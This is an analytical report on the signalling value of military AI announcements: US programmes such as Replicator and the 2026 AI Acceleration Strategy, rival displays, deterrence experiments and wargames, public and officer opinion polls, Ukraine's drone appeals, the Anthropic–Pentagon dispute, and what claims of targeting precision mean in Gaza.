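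Work talked about revealing technology to deter rivals, but he and Hagel mostly revealed a direction for research. Rivals learned where American money would go but very little about how well any system worked.

Replicator came closer to a claim that outsiders could test. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, citing China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. This was a denial strategy, since an invasion fleet would have to get past drones cheap enough for the United States to lose. Announcing a quantity and a deadline also made it slightly harder for the Pentagon to back out, because a failure would be embarrassing.

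The Pentagon then withheld much of what an outsider would need to check the claim. It named some of the drones it was buying, including the Switchblade 600, which circles overhead before diving into its target, but kept others secret. When the deadline arrived in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. Secrecy about the models makes some sense for deterrence, because Chinese planners who don't know which drones they would face must prepare for several kinds. Deterrence is a weaker reason to hide the total, because the program was meant to field drones in large numbers and a count reveals little about how any of them works. A rival would reasonably suspect that the Pentagon withheld the count because it was low.

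In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced its AI Acceleration Strategy. Hegseth signed the memo on January 9 and presented it on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defense contractors. The memo's stated aim is to speed up "America's Military AI Dominance" by making the department an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth ordered seven projects, including ones on drone swarms, on AI agents that help to plan and carry out attacks, and on giving the department's three million personnel access to commercial AI models. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration. He also told officials to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

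In *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, its public announcement of the plan, the department promised to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force." Secretary of War Pete Hegseth launched the strategy with a speech to company staff, officials and members of Congress at SpaceX in Texas. In the department's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said America must lead so that "no adversary can exploit that same technology" to threaten it. He also accused potential adversaries of "running a wartime arms race."

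This is the language of competition. The word "deterrence" appears only once in the six-page memo, in the description of Project Grant, which is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results." Hegseth did not explain the phrase. It seems to mean using AI to plan pressure on rivals and measure how they respond, in which case AI would help run the deterrence policy rather than itself frighten rivals. Other readers see the strategy as a whole as a message to foreigners. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, call American AI leadership an "external signaling mechanism." That is their inference, and Hegseth gave no such purpose in the memo.

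### Peacocking

Critics call announcements like this one "AI peacocking," meaning that governments make bold claims about systems that aren't reliable enough to justify them. Parts of the memo support that criticism. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow fielding, and he wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. He ordered measures of how fast units deploy the tools, how much they use them and how the tools affect missions, but not of error rates. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity," but those test whether a model answers questions truthfully, not whether it can tell a launcher from a truck. Progress reports go to senior officials, so outsiders can't check them.

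In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung call AI a "PR instrument" that the Pentagon uses to seek more tax money. If they are right, Congress was the main audience, and any effect on Beijing was a by-product.

The best reply is that the memo was an order to the Pentagon's own staff, with deadlines and a named leader for each project, and that reorganizing a bureaucracy takes more resources than issuing a press release. On this view, a Chinese analyst who reads the memo learns something about American intentions. The technology also exists. American companies make some of the world's strongest AI models, and within two months of the speech American forces were using AI to sort targets in a large war. Waiting for finished, fully tested systems before saying anything would also mean years of silence while the technology changes.

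This reply is convincing about intent but much less so about reliability. Chinese planners thinking about Taiwan would want to know how American software performs against jamming, decoys and a capable navy, which neither the memo nor the Iran campaign shows.

A claim about military AI can deter rivals even if it is false. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a naval blockade by autonomous weapons set to attack anything that comes too close. He asks whether the weapons work predictably and whether the approaching side has been given the impression that they do.

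| | The approaching side thinks the weapons work | The approaching side is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons work predictably | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| The weapons do not | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Successful peacocking is a tripwire bluff that deters a rival for as long as the rival believes it. One risk is that the bluffer's own commanders believe it too and rely on weapons that then fail. Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of the four types because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if someone crosses it.

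Sacks also argues that showing a new autonomous weapon in a large exercise may deter more than hiding it, partly because China would infer that the United States has better ones in reserve. China has less reason to infer this from an announcement with nothing to back it up.

### Chinese, Russian and North Korean displays

America's rivals emphasize hardware more. At a parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025, China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots that state media call "wolves" and say can scout, carry supplies and shoot. Foreign analysts could judge the drones' size and what weapons they might carry, but not whether the drones could find a target without a human operator, which is the ability the AI label refers to.

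In March 2025 North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI, and it published photographs of a drone hitting a target shaped like a tank. The photographs don't show whether the drone used AI, since one steered by a person would look the same. Kim's main deterrent is nuclear, so his drones probably add little to an enemy's fear of him. The reports may still help to persuade South Korea that his conventional forces are catching up.

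Russian officials have made some of the boldest claims. In 2017 President Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world." Laird (2020) cites the remark in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* as an example of the exaggerated forecasts that have too much influence on the debate. Also in 2017, the arms maker Kalashnikov told the state news agency TASS that it had developed a gun module that used neural networks to identify targets and decide whether to fire. In May 2018 Russia paraded the Uran-9, a remote-controlled robot tank, through Red Square. A month later Russian military researchers disclosed that the Uran-9 had repeatedly lost contact with its operators in Syria and had trouble firing on the move.

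Russia makes a different kind of threat with Status-6, now called Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to cross an ocean and strike the American coast in retaliation for an attack on Russia. Submarines would launch it from Arctic waters, and it would travel at perhaps 100 kilometers an hour while evading defenses. According to a RAND paper on AI and nuclear war, radio links work poorly under water, so the drone would have to steer itself, which advances in AI had only recently made possible. Its deterrent effect comes mostly from the warhead. AI supports the claim that the drone would get through, but Russia already has hundreds of missiles that would.

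### How Chinese analysts read American claims

The best evidence on whether rivals notice and believe announcements comes from Chinese journals. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) examines 140 articles from China's leading academic database, published between 1988 and 2022, with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Many of the writers were military officers or defense industry engineers. They published very little on the subject until 2015, when the number of articles began to rise quickly.

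Many Chinese strategists took the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy as a serious plan to strengthen American conventional deterrence or preserve an American lead. Wang Li, of a state-owned electronics company, wrote that it was meant to widen the gap and that "being backward means being under the control of others." He concluded that China urgently needed to catch up.

The other reason was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The most cited and downloaded article in the sample explains how AlphaGo works and what it could mean for military command. AlphaGo's makers were not trying to deter anyone, but unlike the Pentagon's speeches, the matches were a public test against a strong opponent who chose his own moves, and a weak program would have lost. The speeches and the matches came so close together that nobody can say how much of the Chinese alarm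 was due to the speeches.

Some Chinese writers had doubts. *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood, 2016) describes an early article by two Chinese air force academics, who thought the strategy would be very expensive and that the United States would struggle to keep its edge because technology spreads so easily. Ye Jianjun, of a military academy, dismissed the strategy as "Cold War thinking." In 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned China's own forces against reforms based on a vague idea of what AI can do. These writers mostly favor military AI, and their public writings do not reveal what China's leaders believe.

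The articles suggest that the American message reached its audience and that many readers believed it, at least in outline. These readers recommended that China build more AI. This is consistent with deterrence, since a state can arm itself and still decide not to attack. But if China does catch up, it will regain confidence in its chances, and the announcement will have deterred it only temporarily.

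Chinese analysts also study ways to defeat an opponent's AI, which would weaken deterrence by denial even if they believed every American claim. Defense One (2025) describes proposals to disguise engine vibrations, feed algorithms inputs that send them on fruitless searches, and strike data centers. Chinese experts surveyed by CSET expected AI to improve target tracking and strikes, but worried that specially crafted inputs could trick it. They were also optimistic that AI would make it cheaper to signal and to deploy force. Cheaper signals can help deterrence, but they are also easier to fake.

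Rivals may also use AI to analyze announcements. The Chinese military wants AI systems that process huge volumes of public information to support strategic decisions, and for that reason CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* advises American policymakers to rethink their approach to signaling and deterrence. An official who conveys a warning through tone or context cannot assume that such a system will detect it.

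### Experiments on automated threats

The most direct experimental evidence comes from *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), which tested whether a nuclear threat is more persuasive when a computer would carry it out. The reasoning builds on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up control in a similar way, and the computer will not hold back from a suicidal launch unless someone programs it to.

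In all three experiments, people in Britain read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, he keeps the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect such an attack.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version of the threat. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the ordinary one, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. Twenty percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 percent for the ordinary threat. Even so, 42 to 47 percent of each group supported British strikes.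 The automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending, so it brought Russia less of a backlash than the researchers had expected.

The researchers repeated the study in February 2024 with about 1,060 people and milder wording that left out the sentence saying a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more credible. Its effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant.

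The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, yet they thought a nuclear strike equally likely in both cases, at about 39 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system and more anxious to avoid the worst outcome, or that they found it easier to explain to voters why they backed down when the threat was so unusual. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the result. The experiment did not show the expected mechanism, in which people back down because the threat is more believable, among the people closest to real decisions.

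The design also skips the hardest step in practice, which is verifying that the system is switched on. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed this, but a real government would have to establish it for itself. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their summary for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a state would be very unlikely to share its source code, and that states would have an incentive to bluff if automation made threats more effective. They argue that a target might still give way if it thought the system could well be real. They also call effects of 9 to 13 points modest, and they firmly advise NATO governments against automating nuclear launch.

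We can learn little about Maven or Replicator from these findings. A nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be mad, so taking the decision away from humans makes the threat more believable. Few people doubt that the United States would shoot at an invasion fleet if it had decided to fight, but they do doubt whether it would decide to fight and whether its weapons would work. Automation does much less to settle those doubts.

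### A wargame with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame involving conventional weapons. Players representing China, the United States, Japan and other countries fought out a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. Some players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve by giving up some human control.

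In one move of a wargame described by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Japan and the United States held a large exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their warships' missile defenses set to act on their own. China only watched, but its next step was to blockade a Japanese port, so at best the signal deterred a direct attack on the ships.

The crisis then escalated in a way nobody had planned. China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets. The Chinese players had thought attacking machines was low-risk, but it drew the allies into a deadly fight.

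RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. An older idea that Sacks recalls in his article helps explain why. A Soviet invasion of West Berlin would have killed American troops stationed there, and everyone expected those deaths to bring the United States into the war. A destroyed drone creates much less pressure to respond. Drones from a program like Replicator might therefore do more to sink an invasion fleet than to convince China that the United States would join the war. However, RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look to others like a weaker commitment.

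This was a single game, and other players might have chosen differently. RAND calls the report exploratory. It is more useful for showing how a signal can go wrong than for estimating how often that would happen.

### What nobody has observed

There is no public evidence that any government has called off an attack because another government announced it had military AI. China has not invaded Taiwan since the Third Offset began, but an amphibious invasion is extremely difficult, the United States has nuclear weapons, and a war would wreck trade that China depends on. Any of these could explain China's restraint without AI.

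Each existing study covers part of the path from announcement to decision. The Chinese articles are evidence that analysts noticed American plans and took them seriously. The British experiments assume belief and measure what people say they would do, and the wargame shows what players did when nothing real was at stake. Evidence on the decision itself would have to come from inside a rival government, such as a planning document in which officials lowered their estimate of success because of an American claim about AI. Green and Long had similar evidence for submarines, where a spy's disclosure preceded a visible change in Soviet deployments, but nothing comparable is public for AI.

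## Announcing AI to win support at home and from allies

Officials who announce military AI also address people on their own side, including voters, the legislators who fund programs, potential recruits, investors and allied governments. Few of them can check a claim about targeting software the way a rival's intelligence service would try to. But they can easily ignore the claim, and may care more about the war itself, or about who decides to kill, than about how fast a program searches images.

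### What each audience hears

Governments tell voters and soldiers' families that machines will keep soldiers out of danger. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, writes that growing aversion to casualties helped make armed drones "a quintessential weapon of war." He adds that drones let officials avoid public oversight of the use of force, presumably because a government that loses no pilots has less to explain. The same promise may attract recruits, who would otherwise face the danger.

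Claims that AI speeds up military work can lead people to expect quick success. Admiral Cooper said that days of work now take seconds, and a listener might conclude that AI would shorten the war with Iran, though Cooper never said so. Being ahead in AI also makes a military look modern and competent, which matters to an ally choosing whose software to buy or whose command network to join.

Legislators hear that AI saves money and staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeats the claim that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 support staff. The comparison is hard to judge because the twenty may not include the engineers who maintain the software.

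In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It said little about what the companies would do for the money, but their investors could still see from the announcement that the military was a serious customer.

### American opinion before and during the Iran war

In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing such weapons, support rose to 53 percent, and strong support roughly doubled, to 25 percent. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 87 percent of Americans think AI attacks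 by foreign governments are at least somewhat likely.

That 14-point rise is the best polling evidence that the competitive language of the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy could persuade voters. But people can accept an arms race without making it a priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

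Human control is also the most popular position in polls about war. On February 25, 2026, three days before the campaign against Iran began, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with equal support among Democrats and Republicans. Only 21 percent favored developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent wanted the military to research them but not deploy them.

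Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults again from March 6 to 8, after Captain Hawkins had confirmed the use of AI against Iran and just before Cooper's video. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned the poll, and the results appear in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Seventy-three percent supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force. Asked whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life, 57 percent said no and 29 percent said yes. One question contrasted "meaningful human judgment" with leaving decisions "entirely" to AI, which makes it easy to agree with, but the other answers also favored human control.

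An assurance that humans make the decisions therefore offers most Americans something they already want. The polls don't show whether it raises support for a war, because neither compared people who had heard it with people who had not.

Support for the Iran war itself was low from the start. In a PBS News/NPR/Marist poll from the first week, 56 percent opposed military action and 44 percent supported it (Loffman, 2026, *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds*). By late July, 33 percent said the war had been worth fighting and 64 percent said it had not (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting*). The questions differ, so the polls don't measure a decline, but neither shows any sign of the rally in support that often follows the start of a war. News coverage mostly attributed the low support to gas prices, but University of Maryland researchers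 who reviewed polls on the war think this explanation is incomplete (University of Maryland, 2026).

Publicity about AI clearly did not make the war popular, though these polls can't rule out that it kept support from falling further. Publicity also could not make up for the absence of the faster success it had promised. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2026) concluded that AI had significantly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran without producing strategic success. Voters could see how the war was going, and they were paying more for gas.

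### Opinion in nine countries

A government that wants to impress foreigners also needs to know what they think. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and among lethal uses it fell as the human role shrank. The fully autonomous system was rated lowest in every country. Most of what governments announce is decision support, which people object to less, so officials usually have an easier case to make.

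General opinions about AI predicted support for military AI best. On a seven-point scale, people who rated AI's benefits to society two points higher rated military AI about 0.9 points higher, while people who were two points more hawkish rated it about 0.3 points higher. Moral opposition to machines that kill on their own made almost no difference to the overall score, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system.

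Attitudes to particular countries mattered much less. In Britain, two extra points of trust in the United States were associated with less than 0.1 points of extra support. Distrust of Russia had a similarly small association with support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. An American announcement therefore seems unlikely to win over allied publics merely because it comes from an ally. Allied governments may react differently, since their defense ministers also have to consider price, performance and the risk of depending on American software.

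People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which surprised Jungherr and colleagues. They suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful, and want their own army to have it for the same reason. The Gallup result fits this explanation. But a one-time survey can't establish what caused people's opinions, and someone who likes AI may like all of its uses.

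### Experiments on what changes people's minds

Experiments are better at establishing causes because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an online experiment in the United States in 2015. Autonomous weapons had the support of 61 percent of people who read that the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, compared with 41 percent of those who read that the weapons were for attack and worked no better. Because the descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the 20-point difference.

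The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in experiments that public support for autonomous weapons rises when people read that the weapons are necessary, as decades of research on how elites frame issues would predict (*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). Another political scientist, Charli Carpenter, objected that such experiments lead people to think only about usefulness and leave out moral concerns and unwanted side effects (*How not to measure the public conscience*, Duck of Minerva, 2016).

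Carpenter's objection is serious for anyone who wants to know what the public really believes. It matters less for predicting the effect of an announcement, because officials leave out the same things. The greater difficulty is that, outside experiments, other people respond to official claims. A citizen who hears that AI protects soldiers may hear about a bombed school the same evening, and few experiments include both messages.

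Some people may stay opposed to military AI no matter how much good news governments announce. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) argues that how stable attitudes are depends on moral conviction and on whether people object to the weapon itself or to its results. A lower error rate might persuade someone who worries about mistakes, but not someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill. In a December 2020 Ipsos poll in 28 countries, 62 percent of respondents opposed the use of weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and 21 percent supported it (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong*, 2021). Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign that paid for the survey, and the question did not mention any advantages of the weapons.

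Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target also changes public support for autonomous weapons. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment that found similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. So a government has more to gain from claiming that its AI is accurate than from describing how bad the enemy is, if people believe the claim.

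In three experiments with a representative American sample, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found that a system's degree of autonomy had little effect on whether people thought it was reliable. Greater autonomy did reduce their trust in the system as something like a partner, and the blame they placed on the operator after a mistake. Together with the polls, this suggests that many people want a human in charge both for moral reasons and because they doubt the machine.

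Lushenko reports that in two earlier studies of American drone strikes, he and his coauthors varied details about the targets, such as their sex, skin color and location. Support was highest among people who read none of these details. A total like Cooper's 5,500 targets also gives no information about who was there.

### What officers and cadets think

Soldiers are an audience too, because an army gains little from software that its officers refuse to use. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Lushenko randomly assigned each officer one of five scenarios. Four described AI used for either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and the fifth was a baseline without these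 details. Officers then rated their trust and support from one to five.

When AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, officers' trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the baseline group, and their support was 18.3 percent lower. With human oversight, trust in strategic AI was only 10.5 percent lower. Officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that their own services are promoting. If so, publicity inside the military can lead officers to support systems they do not trust, which is dangerous because they will have to rely on them. His sample does not represent the whole military, and officers in other posts might answer differently.

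He also found that officers trusted AI more if they believed that other countries' adoption forces the United States to follow. The threat of a rival therefore seems to influence professionals as well as the Gallup sample.

Kahn and colleagues measured behavior as well as opinion. They had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide within seconds whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then usually received advice, labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The label also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

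Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made no significant difference. A comparison group of 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, changed their answers more often overall, but the description of testing hardly affected them (11.7 against 11.4 percent). They took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect the spread of AI since then.

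Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, which is reasonable since a well-tested adviser normally deserves more trust. In this experiment, however, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the cadets were responding to a label that was unrelated to the quality of the advice. An official can therefore make young officers somewhat more willing to rely on a system by saying that it has passed extensive tests, whether or not it has. Experienced troops may ask for more, since their willingness to work with AI depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations, according to Brookings' *Trust but verify*.

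### Ukraine's appeal for men, money and weapons

Ukraine has more urgent reasons than the United States to publicize autonomous weapons. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine* reports that Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov, on taking office, disclosed that 200,000 soldiers had left their units without permission and that two million men of military age were evading mobilization. Frontline units are at 50 to 60 percent of authorized strength. Fedorov says that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV [drone] operators from the battlefield." The near-term plan is to let them work from anywhere in the country, and the eventual aim is full autonomy.

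By publicizing military AI, Ukraine promises safer service to men avoiding the draft and shows foreign donors a way it could hold its lines with fewer soldiers. In late 2025 armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days, a result donors can cite when they ask their parliaments for money. Fedorov's figures also made the appeal more believable, because a government that only wanted to boast would not tell Russia how many soldiers it lacks.

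Ukraine publicly attributes a smaller role to AI than foreign commentators sometimes do. On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used drones hidden in trucks to attack bomber bases deep inside Russia. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that evening that the operation had involved 117 drones and the same number of operators. A few days later the SBU said that AI had guided some of the drones along planned routes after they lost their signal, so by this account AI was a backup for human operators.

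The following month Zelensky told the New York Post that he wanted a deal in which the United States would buy Ukrainian drones and Ukraine would buy American weapons. Few of the announcements considered so far have such an explicit commercial purpose. AI's contribution to the drones' appeal is much less clear. Buyers had good reason to want drones that had just reached Russia's bombers, however they were guided, and Ukraine's allies had already been arming it for three years.

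### Does AI publicity serve the Pentagon's budget?

Abou-Elias and Hartung think American AI publicity is also a way of raising money, because the Pentagon presents each new technology as a miracle and uses it to justify more spending. During the Vietnam War, General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, believed that electronic sensors might change warfare as much as the helicopter or the tank had. The Viet Cong found fairly simple ways around them. The Pentagon and its contractors had promised one bomb per target in the 1991 Gulf War, but congressional auditors later found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.

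Abou-Elias and Hartung also point out that companies benefit. Salesforce, a business software company, won an Army contract worth $5.6 billion over ten years and said its product would help troops make "quicker, more effective decisions." Cooper praised AI in almost the same terms. A company and a commander can honestly agree about this, but the company has a financial interest in saying so.

The department argues that speed protects the American lead over China, and that buying models from private companies, which have already invested heavily in AI, should be quicker than developing its own. When the Pentagon announced the July 2025 awards, Doug Matty, then its chief AI officer, said that commercial products would "accelerate the use of advanced AI" in essential military tasks. The 18th Airborne Corps example supports him to some extent, because an army that can do the same work with far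 fewer people has a reasonable argument for buying the software.

The small size of the contracts complicates the budget theory. The four awards totaled at most $800 million, less than a tenth of one percent of the $891 billion that YouGov gives as the department's spending in 2026. Abou-Elias and Hartung could reply that the contracts matter less than the impression of a modernizing military, which makes the whole budget easier to defend. That is possible, but the public does not seem to have been persuaded. In July 2026 YouGov found that 30 percent of Americans favored raising the department's spending to $1.14 trillion in 2027 and 55 percent opposed it. Support was 65 percent among Republicans and 11 percent among Democrats, a gap that probably has more to do with partisanship than with AI. However, Congress decides the budget, and a poll of the public doesn't measure what persuades a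 congressional committee.

### When Anthropic broke the silence

The Pentagon said very little about the July 2025 awards for months, citing national security. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) describes how a contract dispute ended that silence. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained these limits in public on February 26, 2026.

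Senior officials replied that they did not plan to use AI to spy on Americans and that people would always oversee unmanned weapons. But they insisted that a company could not restrict how the Pentagon uses AI. "We won't have any BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties," said Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. Michael also brought up using AI to help shoot down enemy missiles in a nuclear war, which had not been part of the public argument. He had asked Amodei during the negotiations whether Anthropic would object to this, and Amodei reportedly said it would not.

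The dispute is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do than of how the military uses AI, though Klare treats it as evidence of use. A customer may refuse a restriction on principle without planning to break it, and Klare himself finds no sign that the department had joined the immigration authorities in using AI for domestic surveillance. The evidence of actual use came from press reports that Claude had supported the Maduro raid and the Iran strikes.

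Officials lost much of their control over the story in this episode. They gave their assurances about human oversight in reply to a supplier, at a time the supplier had chosen. Outside experts then discussed what officials had left out. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that on March 3 Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies military lawyers, told Fortune that the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without AI. Jones inferred this from the speed and number of the strikes, but he still made a larger claim for AI than Cooper did in the video eight days later. By then, Cooper was joining a discussion that others had started.

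Few voters had followed the start of the dispute. In ITIF's poll, taken the day before Amodei's statement, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about it and 12 percent had heard a lot. Among those who knew of it, 50 percent thought penalizing Anthropic would be government overreach, and 35 percent thought it necessary for national security. When asked whom they trusted most on decisions about AI, 22 percent of all respondents chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 percent chose the military, 14 percent chose AI companies, and a quarter were not sure.

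A government that buys AI from commercial companies will find it hard to prevent such disclosures, because the companies must also answer to customers and employees who may dislike military work. In an early case, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven. Google gave up the contract, and Palantir took over the work. In 2026 it was harder for the Pentagon to change suppliers quietly, since the military was reportedly already using Claude in a war. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and on March 6 protesters objected to it by setting up signs with pictures of robot dogs on the National Mall in Washington.

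## Claims that AI makes strikes more precise

Officials can benefit from calling AI accurate, because the risk of hitting the wrong target is one of the few facts that changed support for autonomous weapons in survey experiments. But a claim of precision can refer to the weapon, the choice of target, the forecast of bystander deaths, or the toll of a whole campaign, and a government can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

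| What "precise" can mean | What one would measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its aim point | Distance from the aim point to the impact | Whether anyone should have aimed there |
| The army identifies the target correctly | Share of the people or objects it struck that were what it thought they were | How many bystanders died |
| The army correctly estimates civilian harm | Predicted deaths against actual deaths, strike by strike | Whether the commander accepted a high number |
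| The campaign kills fewer civilians | Civilian deaths with AI against deaths without it | Whether AI, or a change in rules or weapons, made the difference |

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) typically respond to criticism over civilian deaths in Gaza by saying that they use precision munitions. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, the institute's analyst Noah Sylvia explains why this does not answer the critics. A precise bomb is likely to hit what its crew aims at, while a discriminate strike hits only the intended target. The 2,000-pound GBU-31 is precise when fitted with a guidance kit, but it can kill people hundreds of meters away.

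An American strike in Syria in October 2019 went wrong in a different way. While special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's computer vision detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a helicopter attack. According to Barakat, a survivor, he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. Shabibi writes that the military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the helicopters hit it, but the mistake was in deciding what the vehicle was. An official could still truthfully credit AI with spotting something that people had missed.

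### Israel's changing account

Israel's public statements about its targeting software first emphasized the number of targets. According to Sylvia's *Israel's Targeting AI* (RUSI), the Israeli air force had struck every target it knew of within a few weeks in earlier wars, so in 2019 the government announced a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build up a supply of targets before the next war. Israel then said that it had used AI in its brief war in Gaza in May 2021, which headlines called the first "AI war." The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), a mostly sympathetic account by four legal scholars, credits one of the tools with generating 200 target options in seconds, a task that would have taken many analysts weeks.

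In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists." It scored people by how closely they resembled known militants, and the unit decided how high a score made someone a target. He stressed that "people of flesh and blood" made the final decisions. In a September 2024 review of Israel's digital tools, Human Rights Watch concluded that he was describing either Lavender, a system that rates people, or another tool built on the same technology.

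In November 2023, after Hamas's October 7 attack on Israel and the start of the war in Gaza, the IDF explained on its website that Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel," helped it produce targets "at a fast pace." Habsora recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The IDF said the goal was a "complete match" between the program's recommendation and the analyst's. Such a match does not guarantee accuracy, although the phrase suggests it, because the analyst and the program can both be wrong, and an analyst in a hurry will agree with the program more often.

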